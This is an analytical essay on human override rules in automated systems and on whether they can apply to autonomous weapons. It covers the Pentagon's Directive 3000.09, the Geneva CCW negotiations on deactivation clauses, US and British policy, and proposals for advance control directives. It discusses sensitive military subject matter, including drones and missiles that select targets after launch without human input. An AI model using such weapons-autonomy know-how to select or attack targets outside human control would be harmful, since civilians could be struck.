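# Human override rules in aviation, nuclear command and other automated systems, and whether they can apply to weapons

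## What an override is and which weapons pick targets after launch

A human override is an action by which a person stops, changes or takes over what an automated system is doing. Examples include a pilot disconnecting the autopilot, a reactor operator shutting down the reactor by hand, and a safety officer destroying a rocket that has veered off course. Regulators of aircraft, reactors and rockets have long specified who may override these systems and how. The same question now arises for weapons because some can find and attack a target without human input after launch.

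Armies and navies have had weapons of this kind for decades, mostly for narrow tasks such as shooting down incoming missiles. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, says states are loosening the limits on where such weapons may operate and what they may be used against, while AI takes a larger part in choosing targets.

### The forms of override

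"Override" covers actions that differ in their timing and in the state in which they leave the system. In a veto, a person rejects an action the machine has proposed but not yet taken. In a takeover, the person does the job instead, as when a driver takes the wheel back from a parking assistant. A temporary intervention only suspends or adjusts the machine's work. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) gives the example of a driver who halts an automatic parking manoeuvre until a group of preschoolers has passed, after which the car continues. An abort ends an engagement after launch by diverting, disarming or destroying the weapon. An emergency stop halts the entire system, which someone must then restart. Permanent deactivation takes a system, or one of its functions, out of use.

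The form of an override affects whether people use it. Restarting after an emergency stop can be slow and expensive, so operators tend to avoid the button and let a doubtful process run. Herrmann also describes truck drivers who switch off their brake assistant near motorway entrances, because cars cutting in trigger unwanted braking, and who then sometimes forget to switch it back on. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a fixed time. Some weapons could be paused in a similar way. A gun battery defending a base can hold fire while a friendly aircraft passes, and a drone circling over an area can keep circling. A missile in its last seconds of flight cannot wait, so the only override it could have is an abort.

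### What an override rule has to settle

A rule that "a human can override the system" is of little use to the person at the console unless it specifies who may act, by when, on what information, with what control, and what safe state the action must produce. A safe state is a condition in which the system no longer threatens harm. In the case of the stray rocket, a designated safety officer watches tracking data that show where the rocket is and where its wreckage would fall. Before that point reaches a populated area, the officer sends a destruct command by radio, and the debris comes down in a zone that the range has cleared. If no one were designated, everyone in the control room might wait for someone else to act, and an officer without tracking data would have to guess when to send the command.

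An override can work only if the time available is at least as long as the time required. The time available runs from the first usable sign of an error to the last moment when stepping in can change the outcome. The time required is how long the person and the equipment need to notice and understand the error, decide what to do, send the command and have it take effect.

Herrmann asks for an interface that gives the user a selective view of the automated process and shows the possible steps. Its controls should let a person start, end and sometimes revise an intervention quickly and robustly. These demands are sensible, but they rest on design reasoning. Herrmann notes that no empirical study has yet derived requirements for such interfaces. The idea of a safe state fits weapons worst, because a parked car is harmless but an airborne weapon with a live warhead has to come down somewhere.

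### In the loop, on the loop, and the three US categories

Debates about weapons usually describe the human as in, on or out of a "loop" of decisions. In Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early call for a ban, a human is "in the loop" if the robot can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. The human is "on the loop" if the robot does both under the oversight of an operator who can override it, and "out of the loop" if the robot needs no human input.

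US policy turns on who selects the target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, defines three categories in its glossary:

- A semi-autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, should engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.
- An autonomous weapon is one that, after someone has activated it, can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator.
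- An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose design lets operators step in and end an engagement, even after a malfunction, before damage reaches unacceptable levels.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, equates semi-autonomous with "in the loop", supervised with "on the loop" and autonomous with "out of the loop". This is handy but slightly inaccurate, because the primer treats supervised and autonomous weapons as separate categories, while the directive's glossary defines supervised weapons as a subset of autonomous ones. Under the directive, a weapon with a stop button is therefore still autonomous unless a human selects the target.

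Diplomats in the Geneva-based Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS) have been using much the same test in their negotiations. The group's *Rolling text* (2025) provisionally characterises such a weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Delegates were still adjusting the wording at the group's final session of 2026. Israel's representative welcomed the addition of "with lethal force", according to the United Nations transcript.

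A system can be designed with a human "on the loop" and still be poorly supervised. Human Rights Watch counts a weapon as fully autonomous if a human is nominally on the loop but supervision is so limited that the weapon is effectively "out of the loop". Supervision can become that limited through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A supervisor with a working override button, plenty of time and a clear screen can still approve whatever appears. Herrmann discusses the attitude behind this bias as "over-trust", meaning trust that exceeds the system's actual reliability.

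The US definitions may change. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. No replacement was publicly known by early December, so the January 2023 wording is still the one to use.

### An engagement, stage by stage

A person's chances to step in depend on how far the engagement has gone. The table shows the stages for a weapon that searches for its target after launch. A command link is the radio, satellite or cable connection that lets a person send commands to the weapon.

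| Stage | What happens | What a person can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | A commander approves the attack and sets its limits: what the weapon may strike, where, and for how long | Refuse, or narrow the limits |
| Launch | The crew releases the weapon | Hold it back, up to the moment of release |
| Search | The weapon travels to the area and its sensors scan for a match | Redirect, recall or abort, if there is a command link and the design allows it |
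| Target selection | The weapon settles on an object to attack | Veto the choice, if the weapon reports it and waits for an answer; otherwise abort |
| Final commitment | The weapon passes the point after which no command can change the outcome | Nothing from here on |
| Impact | The warhead detonates | Nothing |

The timing of target selection depends on the type of weapon. The directive defines target selection as the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. In a semi-autonomous weapon, a person does this, often before launch, and the weapon later searches for what that person chose. An autonomous weapon can select a target long after anyone last looked at the area. It strikes when its sensors detect something that fits what the ICRC (2022) calls a generalised "target profile", so the person who launched it may not know which object it will hit.

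Final commitment always comes before impact because a command needs time to arrive and take effect. A weapon's design can make it come even earlier. Operators of earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a small American attack drone, did most of the flying but had to give up control for the final dive, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article in the online law and policy journal Just Security.

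### What stays in human hands after launch

Ship and base defences leave the most room for an override. One example is the Counter-Rocket, Artillery, and Mortar system, or C-RAM, which protects bases against incoming fire and was the subject of a presentation at the ICRC's *Expert Meeting* (2021). When such a defence runs automatically, computers detect and track targets and shoot at them, but the crew can stay at the console and order it to cease fire. This can't call back rounds already in the air, but it can prevent the next burst. The Pentagon classes supervised defences of this sort separately when they are aimed at objects, and gives them a lighter approval process.

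Homing missiles that lock on after launch leave the operator much less control. The American anti-ship missile Harpoon can fly towards a ship's expected position and switch on its radar seeker only when it gets near. The directive's glossary classes such missiles as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures maximise the probability that, when the seeker switches on, the only targets in its "acquisition basket" (the area it can search) are ones an operator selected. The operator is therefore relying on a forecast of what will be there. If a ferry has sailed into the basket in the meantime, the seeker may home on it.

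Loitering munitions are drones that circle over an area and dive onto a target. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, detects and attacks enemy radar emitters, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Its crew chooses a type of target and an area to search. That doesn't qualify it as semi-autonomous, because the glossary doesn't count a general class or type of target as a "specific target group".

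With automatic terminal guidance, a person selects the target and the drone controls the end of its own flight. In June 2025 Ukraine used quadcopters with this guidance against airfields deep inside Russia, in an attack known as Operation Spiderweb. Operators picked the final target groups on their screens. If the radio signal then failed, the drone could correct its own path, use onboard computer vision to identify and prioritise targets, and detonate on impact. Nobody could revise the operators' choice after the signal failed.

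Mines leave the least room for a human override. The US Navy's CAPTOR, a Cold War design, lay moored in deep water and released a homing torpedo when its sensors detected a submarine. People decided where to lay it and what should set it off. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons excludes mines, although a weapon that waits, senses a target and fires at it seems to meet the directive's own definition of autonomy.

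### Where the classes blur

A weapon's hardware often doesn't determine its category. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", and they can carry out a whole mission by themselves. But in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive said that once an Altius has identified a potential target, the operator decides whether to engage. According to Just Security, the Altius could be an autonomous weapon but is reportedly run as a semi-autonomous one. The reverse can happen too. The Turkish maker of the Kargu-2 describes its strikes as fully human-run, but a 2021 United Nations report that it was used in Libya without a data connection to its operator led some analysts to call it fully autonomous, which the maker disputes.

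There is little evidence about the most advanced case, Russia's V2U drone. Just Security, citing Ukrainian intelligence, describes it as reportedly able to perceive, select and engage targets without an operator. CSIS says the V2U is the closest anyone has come to true end-to-end autonomy, which it says nobody has yet fielded, but elsewhere the same paper describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems". It seems safest to treat the V2U as a probable example of a weapon that selects its own targets, though outsiders can't yet judge how well it performs.

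The notion of a specific target group is also imprecise. The glossary's examples include a particular formation of enemy tanks. A hypothetical in Just Security has a brigade send a drone swarm against a formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not specify whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If they may, the commander's choice of a group has become permission to attack tanks in an area, which looks a lot like autonomous selection.

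Software can now merge sensor feeds, pick targets and assign drones to them. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat any such program as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. On that view, one should look for an override in the program as well as on the drone, because an operator might have full power to abort each munition while no one reviews the program that sends them out. The proposal has merit, but it would make the category very wide, since CSIS would include any military software agent whose actions can lead to destruction.

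### The question and the main answers to it

According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a newsletter on the Geneva talks, the chair has asked delegations whether people can in some situations exercise judgement and control indirectly, for instance before the system selects and engages a target. In terms of the five-part rule, the question is which parts a person can still supply after launch, and what should replace the others.

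One view is that a person should be able to interrupt a weapon until impact, so that someone can still correct a mistake discovered late. Another is that the decisive human judgement comes before launch, in the choice of weapon, target, area and time limit. Sceptics doubt that a person's formal say amounts to control. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that AI is shortening the time in which anyone could intervene. Campaigners want fully autonomous weapons banned, and Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) objects to autonomous weapons because they choose and attack targets based on sensor processing rather than human inputs.

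## The case for keeping weapons interruptible until impact

Humanitarian organisations and disarmament campaigners have for years asked governments to guarantee that a person can stop an autonomous weapon for as long as stopping it would still help. Their case is strong, but it could support at least two different rules. One would require a live command link, so that a person can stop a weapon that is going wrong. Another would require a built-in timer, which can stop the weapon only when the time runs out.

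### What can change after launch

The person who launches the weapon doesn't know the specific target, or the exact time or place of the strike, according to an ICRC description quoted by the British disarmament group Article 36 (2024). The decision to launch therefore rests on a forecast, which may be out of date by the time the weapon strikes.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for the Geneva talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), gives the example of an army that borrows a civilian bus to move its soldiers. This temporarily makes the bus a lawful target. If the bus has gone back to carrying civilians by the time a weapon reaches it, the weapon hits a protected object. The sensors may well register the same bus in both cases. Someone who learned of the change could call off the attack, but only if the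 weapon still accepted commands.

A person's legal status can change faster than a vehicle's. A soldier who surrenders, or is too badly wounded to fight on, is no longer a lawful target, and a weapon that looks for human shapes or body heat could easily miss the difference. In a December 2025 paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: Selected Issues*, the ICRC said it was difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not create a significant risk of unlawful strikes. It wants states to ban any autonomous weapon triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, rather than rely on an override.

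The weapon itself may also be faulty. Testers can only try the conditions they think of, and an enemy has good reason to create others, for example by using decoys. The Geneva negotiators seem to accept this, since the December 2025 text of the GGE on LAWS calls not only for realistic testing but also for understandable interfaces, instructions and training to reduce "the risk of unintended engagements". An override matters even more when an army launches many copies of one weapon. A hundred drones running the same software might all mistake the same kind of truck for a missile launcher. If somebody can halt the others after the first mistaken strike, only one truck is lost.

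The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots argued in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered in Geneva in March, that people can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon only if they have meaningful control over it. If such control requires being able to stop the weapon until impact, the argument may be too broad, because commanders answer for where their artillery shells land even though nobody can recall a shell once it is fired.

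At the group's final session, Pakistan's delegate distinguished care (a standard of conduct) from capacity (an ability to act), according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript. If a rule requires only care, a commander who planned diligently has complied with it, whatever the weapon then does. The comparison with artillery fails here because a shell lands roughly where the gunners aim it, whereas an autonomous weapon makes a further choice after launch, and careful planning gives nobody the power to reverse that choice. The capacity to act would make someone answerable while the harm can still be prevented, and not only at an inquiry afterwards.

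### A live link, or limits that work by themselves

The strictest conclusion from all this is that a person must be able to reach the weapon at every moment. Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS* summarises a talk by Dickow that came close to this view. According to the summary, Dickow held that keeping control requires a person to understand the situation, including the state of the weapon and its surroundings, and to have the option "at all times" to intervene and take back control. Article 36 (2016) was less strict, listing "a potential for timely intervention" among the elements of human control, together with reliable technology, accurate information and accountability. A weapon could arguably meet that standard even if its operator lost the ability to intervene some way before impact.

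The ICRC is closer to the softer view. In 2021 it called for effective human supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation. But at the final Geneva session its delegate agreed with Switzerland, Ireland and France that the laws of war require people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. The ICRC would rule out the weapons that are hardest to control and restrict the rest, with deactivation as one of several restrictions.

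The ICRC also wants to confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. This would reduce the need for someone to keep watching the target and override the weapon, because a tank is far less likely than a bus to have become a civilian object by the time the weapon arrives.

Human Rights Watch also combines bans with controls. It would prohibit weapons that always operate without meaningful human control and weapons that select human targets using data such as weight, heat or sound. States would be required to keep every other weapon that selects and engages targets under meaningful human control.

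The choice between a live link and an automatic limit determines which errors people can correct. Suppose a drone may search an area for two hours before shutting itself down. If a bus full of civilians drives in after twenty minutes, the limit won't protect the passengers, though it does guarantee that the drone won't still be searching the next day. With a live link, an operator might save the passengers, as long as someone notices the bus in time and the enemy isn't jamming the signal.

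As a middle option, Norway proposed limiting the number of engagements a weapon may carry out before someone has to authorise it again. The weapon would stop by itself and wait for a person, so it would need a connection only at intervals. If it mistakenly hit a bus, the limit could keep it from hitting another.

### The deactivation clause in the Geneva text

The December 2025 text lists five measures through which states "should ensure" context-appropriate human judgement and control. The fourth is that the weapon can be deactivated "in a timely manner and/or" has a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. A self-destructing munition blows itself up, a self-neutralising one switches itself off, and a self-deactivating one stops working when a component such as its battery runs out.

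The words "and/or" let a state comply by making the weapon possible to deactivate in time, by building in an automatic mechanism, or by doing both. If it chooses only the automatic mechanism, no one needs to be able to communicate with the weapon after launch. Even for the first option, the clause doesn't specify who must be able to deactivate the weapon, or whether this must still be possible once the weapon has begun an attack.

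This is a large concession to states that want weapons to work without a link. But radio barely penetrates seawater and armies jam each other's signals, so strictly requiring a live link would in effect rule out weapons meant for such conditions. Protocols on mines already use automatic mechanisms of this kind. The concession is also easier to defend alongside the other measures on the list, which include limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements. A weapon that may search a small patch of open sea for ten minutes leaves less for an override to correct than one that may search a province for a day.

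The draft report that the chair circulated in July 2026 still contained the clause. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the final session, listed the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon among the parts of paragraph 36 that states should keep. The other parts were a responsible chain of command, operational limits, and assurances that only a human can change the weapon's targets and mission parameters. One of the December measures had been weakened by then, and the ICRC complained that the restriction to military objects had been removed.

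At the session from August 31 to September 4, delegations argued less about the stop function than about the general duty behind it. Ireland wanted the text to require that people remain able to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore objected that this seemed to imply constant human control, which it said contradicts the idea of autonomy and is unworkable in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Norway replied that the wording did not imply this, and argued that if the law requires a judgement at some point, a person must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that point.

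Norway's reading still seems to hold in Singapore's example, because a crew that orders a cease-fire when an airliner approaches is acting on a new judgement without supervising every shot.

Israel wanted a weaker text and argued that people can exercise judgement through the weapon's design, its operating limits and the planning of the mission. It described the listed measures as practical tools to use "where appropriate". The ICRC had argued earlier in the same debate that the measures were already a minimum and that all of them were necessary for autonomous weapons. It also pointed out that some of them require only that the user be able to take certain steps, not necessarily that the user take them.

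The chair's revised draft of September 3 moved some way towards the sceptics by adding "as feasible" to the paragraph on the factors people should consider when exercising judgement. In the United Nations transcript for that afternoon, Sri Lanka warned that the phrase would turn a legal duty into an operational preference. Stop Killer Robots feared that states could now read the measures as an "optional menu". Both had reason to worry, because in a fast battle a commander could nearly always argue that closer human involvement wasn't feasible.

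### What governments adopted, and what they put off

The group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on September 4. The chair described its contents to a preparatory meeting the following week, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report calls for "control and human judgement" and lists measures for exercising them. The December text had "human judgement and control". The standard to meet is now international law applicable in armed conflict, whereas the December text referred to international law in general and the laws of war in particular.

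The new word order matters because "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". Pakistan had warned that readers might think a machine could exercise the control, and Human Rights Watch had asked for "human" to go with both nouns. Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase could suggest continuous human control over a weapon in operation. Stop Killer Robots took some comfort that the September 3 draft still recognised that human beings exercise control.

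The deactivation clause probably stayed in the text in some form. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair announced changes to the measures in the September 3 draft, including splitting one in two and rewording the one on mission parameters, but none to deactivation. By the last day, renumbering had returned the list of measures to paragraph 36. The September 4 transcript records Türkiye's view that nothing in the text requires constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, and that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard.

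Campaigners hoped that the CCW's review conference in November would open treaty negotiations based on this text. Over 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on that basis, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a legally binding protocol, and that Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument or open to one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia held that existing law already covers these weapons. Israel also opposed binding rules, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post.

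The CCW works by consensus, so the opponents could block the proposal. On November 21 the conference gave the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate". States will draft the instrument first and then decide whether it will be binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the outcome a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

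The outcome is worse for those who want a guaranteed power to stop weapons in flight than the September consensus suggested. Even Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control is important for complying with the laws of war, but it wants each state to choose the forms and methods of control. If that view prevails, a government could satisfy the future instrument with a live link, a timer or a careful briefing before launch.

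National law could go further. A US Senate committee's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 includes provisions on supervision, a means of intervention or termination, fail-safe manual control and monitoring data. Supervision and manual control both require a person who can communicate with the weapon, so a timer alone could hardly provide them. The draft has no legal force unless Congress passes it and the president signs it.

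### The missing numbers

A fair objection to the Geneva text is that it contains no numbers. It doesn't define "timely" and sets no minimum success rate for stop commands. The ICRC concedes that the measures set no thresholds, such as a maximum search area or operating time, but argues that the details must vary from case to case, even though the measures themselves are always necessary.

A ship's gun firing at a missile and a drone circling for hours leave such different amounts of time to intervene that any single figure in a treaty would be useless for one of them. But the treaty should still define "timely". If a missile's final run lasts 20 seconds and its abort command takes a minute to arrive and take effect, a state could still describe the missile as a weapon that can be deactivated in a timely manner, and nothing in the December text would clearly contradict it.

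The drafters could fix this without setting one time limit for all weapons, by defining deactivation as timely only if it takes no longer than the time available in the weapon's expected use. The December text already asks states to carry out legal reviews and realistic tests before they deploy such weapons. Those tests could measure how long an abort takes and how often it fails, and the reviewers could compare the results with the missions commanders have in mind.

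Checking the results would be harder. The December text only encourages states to share their review practices, with allowances for national security and commercial secrecy. A government could therefore measure a weapon's abort times honestly, find them too long, and deploy it anyway without any other state knowing.

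## The case for making the human decision before launch

Israel told the Geneva talks that people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its limits and the planning of the mission. On this view, whoever chooses the weapon, the type of target, and the area and duration of the attack exercises control before launch. The argument is stronger than its critics tend to admit, and American policy has been compatible with it since 2012.

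### Why an early decision may be a better one

Before launch, a commander can consult maps, intelligence officers and lawyers, and can postpone the attack if something looks wrong, whereas an operator watching a drone's final dive has only a camera picture and a few seconds. In *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Devitt (2023) argues that training can speed up a soldier's reflexes somewhat, but not the slow, reflective reasoning needed for decisions about killing. Very slow missions are also a problem, because someone overseeing an underwater vehicle that crosses an ocean at a few knots will lose concentration long before anything happens. Devitt therefore wants people to do the careful thinking in advance.

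A command link also has drawbacks. An enemy can jam it, and its transmissions can reveal the position of the weapon or its user. A submarine that has to keep transmitting to its missile is easier to detect. An enemy may also learn to imitate the abort command and call off the missile, which is impossible if the missile has no receiver.

Making the decision before launch may also make it clearer who is responsible for an attack. If a supervisor is expected to catch mistakes after launch, the commander may check less carefully beforehand, and the supervisor may be blamed for someone else's decision. Devitt calls people in this position "cooked" apples, meaning that they are sane and well-meaning but have too small a part in the system to understand or change what it does.

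For decades, armed forces have fired homing missiles, such as the Harpoon, that find their targets without further help from the crew. If that counts as human control, a person can control an attack without being able to communicate with the weapon after launch.

This is a good precedent for short flights against a target that someone has picked out, but a weaker one for long searches, because the area in which a moving target might be grows with the square of the elapsed time. Suppose a crew fires at a warship that can do 20 knots, about 37 kilometres an hour. After ten minutes the ship could be anywhere in a circle of about 120 square kilometres. After two hours the circle covers about 17,000 square kilometres and may contain many more ferries and fishing boats. The precedent is weaker still for a drone that circles for hours looking for anything that resembles a radar, because its crew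 never picked out a particular target.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's directive puts this approach into rules. Its basic rule, in paragraph 1.2.a, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary doesn't define "appropriate". The rule also concerns judgement rather than control, and a commander can exercise judgement while planning a strike and then have no further contact with the weapon. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

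Testing, training and doctrine must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a period and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must terminate the engagement or obtain more input from an operator before continuing. The case for deciding before launch depends on this clause because it applies the commander's limits to the weapon itself. But either response is enough, so a drone that shuts itself down when its search time runs out complies without contacting anyone. The clause also sets no maximum time or area, so a week-long search over a whole province could comply if the commander intended it.

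Paragraph 1.2.a(3) requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, for example one that shows which actions are theirs and which the system will perform. The interface must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. The paragraph doesn't specify that these procedures must still work after launch, so a console that lets the crew switch a missile's target recognition on or off before firing would arguably be enough.

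The directive incorporates five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020. The fifth, "governable", requires the department to have "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Taken alone, this is the nearest thing in the directive to a general duty to keep an override. It applies only to AI capabilities, so it may not cover an older seeker that follows fixed rules, and it leaves open whether a person or the weapon's own software does the disengaging. "Deployed" could mean in flight, or it could mean in service, in which case the Pentagon might comply by grounding a faulty model of drone. Elsewhere the directive has reviewers check that engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour found in operation, which would help with later launches but not with a weapon already in flight.

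The directive almost certainly does not require every weapon to have a command link. Its glossary has a separate category for operator-supervised weapons, which would be pointless if every weapon had to be stoppable. The glossary also lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure. Designers must reduce the resulting risk of unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which is a much weaker requirement than making weapons stop whenever the link drops.

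### Senior review, and the weapons that skip it

Because so little contact is guaranteed after launch, the checks beforehand matter a great deal. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first approval, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second.

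In the first round, reviewers verify, among other things, that the weapon's design and the plan for using it account for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. By the second round, the weapon needs realistic test results, a completed legal review and a system for monitoring changes in how and where forces use it. If a later version has substantially different algorithms, targets or operating environments, it generally has to go through both rounds again.

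Some weapons skip this review and go through ordinary procurement:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as electronic jamming, against equipment.

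Both exemptions for supervised weapons cover only "materiel" targets, such as incoming missiles and drones. A supervised gun that picked out people approaching the fence would still need the three signatures. For the exempt weapons, the Pentagon accepts supervision during use as a partial substitute for review beforehand. A weapon that nobody can supervise may enter service, but senior officials must first accept responsibility for it. This arrangement seems sensible, provided the review is serious.

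The review may not always take place, because the deputy secretary of defense can waive it in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause doesn't cover the design duties in paragraph 1.2.a, so the limits on time and area should still apply. Congress has enacted a provision on notification of these waivers, according to the entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* in AGORA, a database of AI legislation.

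Programme offices may also neglect the rules without a waiver. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog. Officials acknowledged that AI weapons and projects don't always closely follow the Pentagon's AI guidelines. The projects the watchdog surveyed included target recognition, the function on which a decision made before launch depends most. The guidelines are separate from the directive, but the directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's ethical principles and responsible AI strategy.

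The Pentagon's directive does not cover mines, cyber weapons or munitions that an operator guides by hand. Excluding mines lets the Pentagon avoid its most awkward case. People make the entire decision when they lay a mine, and it may still be live years later, when the war is over and only farmers cross the field. A mine that never expires would be hard to reconcile with a duty to finish an attack within an intended time. The history of mines is probably the best warning of the harm an advance decision can do when nobody limits how long it lasts.

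### The revision that has not appeared

All these clauses may soon change. President Trump ordered the update on June 5 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It was due by September 3, but no new text had appeared by early December. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex on sensitive issues, so outsiders may never see everything that relates to weapons.

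Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interpreted the memorandum as a shift from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing speed of adoption. But the memorandum also requires all AI that national security agencies adopt to be "controllable", which it defines as being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Applied literally to weapons, this requirement would be stricter than the 2023 directive, because nobody can monitor a missile that sends back no signal. The words "as needed" weaken it, though, and corrective action could again mean repairing the software before the next launch.

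The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable or materially modify an AI system that American forces depend on. A supplier therefore couldn't keep a private override for a weapon it had sold.

Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the defense secretary a week after the memorandum to ask about safeguards if the revision speeds up fielding, shortens testing or limits human judgement. He said the existing procedures ensure that weapons "are geographically delimited in use" and "allow for termination" (quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). His description is accurate only if termination includes a weapon ending its own attack.

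A defence official told the Washington news site NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). This is wrong in the usual sense of "in the loop", since the directive also covers weapons that pick their own targets after launch. It is true only if the person who launches the weapon counts as being in the loop.

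Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, told NOTUS that the update did not worry him much because the military has its own reasons to want reliable weapons. Those reasons apply to weapons that miss or hit friendly troops, but less clearly to a weapon that reliably destroys military trucks and occasionally destroys a civilian one. Horowitz did want Congress to write the central role of the human into law, which the Senate's draft defence bill would partly do.

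### Britain, and the talks in Shenzhen

British policy is similar. The Ministry of Defence's Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), sets the rules for the ministry's staff on developing and using AI, and requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for it. It implements a 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, which rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement can be either real-time supervision or setting the system's operational parameters.

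So Britain doesn't require a command link for every weapon either. Its policy is firmer than the American directive because it declares one class of weapon unacceptable, while the directive prohibits none. This difference may matter little in practice, because a British commander who has set a search area and a time limit can claim to have been involved, and the weapon then falls outside the class that the policy rejects.

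An understanding between the United States and China could matter more than either policy, but so far it is based on what officials said. According to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents agreed at their November talks in Shenzhen that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks contains that agreement. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) quotes China's account, which was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

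Involving a human in the decision and keeping the weapon "always" under human control are different commitments. A commander who approves a strike an hour before the weapon picks its target has been involved in the decision, but it is much harder to argue that the weapon is "always" under human control during that hour. Without an agreed text, neither government has to choose between the two commitments.

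### Advance control directives

If human control depends entirely on the decision before launch, that decision should require more than a signature. Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", a contract in which a commander authorises an autonomous system's actions ahead of time and accepts moral and legal responsibility for them.

Preparation would start in simulation, where engineers would slow down a fast system or speed up a slow one until people could follow its choices. They would also break a swarm's behaviour into parts a person can understand. The commander would then work through the decisions with experts, including the probabilities and what the system should not do. Devitt asks, for instance, whether an autonomous vessel should help a stranded boat if this would reveal its own position. The written directive would record the answers, and if something went wrong, investigators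 could compare the system's behaviour with what the commander had authorised. Devitt proposes this method but doesn't specify the legal requirements or operational limits a real directive would need.

The model comes from medicine. Since the 1970s, patients have used advance care directives to refuse treatments such as tube feeding or resuscitation in case they later become unable to decide for themselves. Their record is mixed, which weakens the case for copying them. Devitt acknowledges that directives have helped some people with dementia, and some older New Yorkers during the pandemic, but also that plenty of research finds no link between them and the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and few people discuss their wishes in enough depth to cover what actually happens. Devitt answers that engineers can limit a machine to the functions people can plan for, and that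 the machine will not depart from what was agreed. This is a fair reply, but it supports only narrow permissions.

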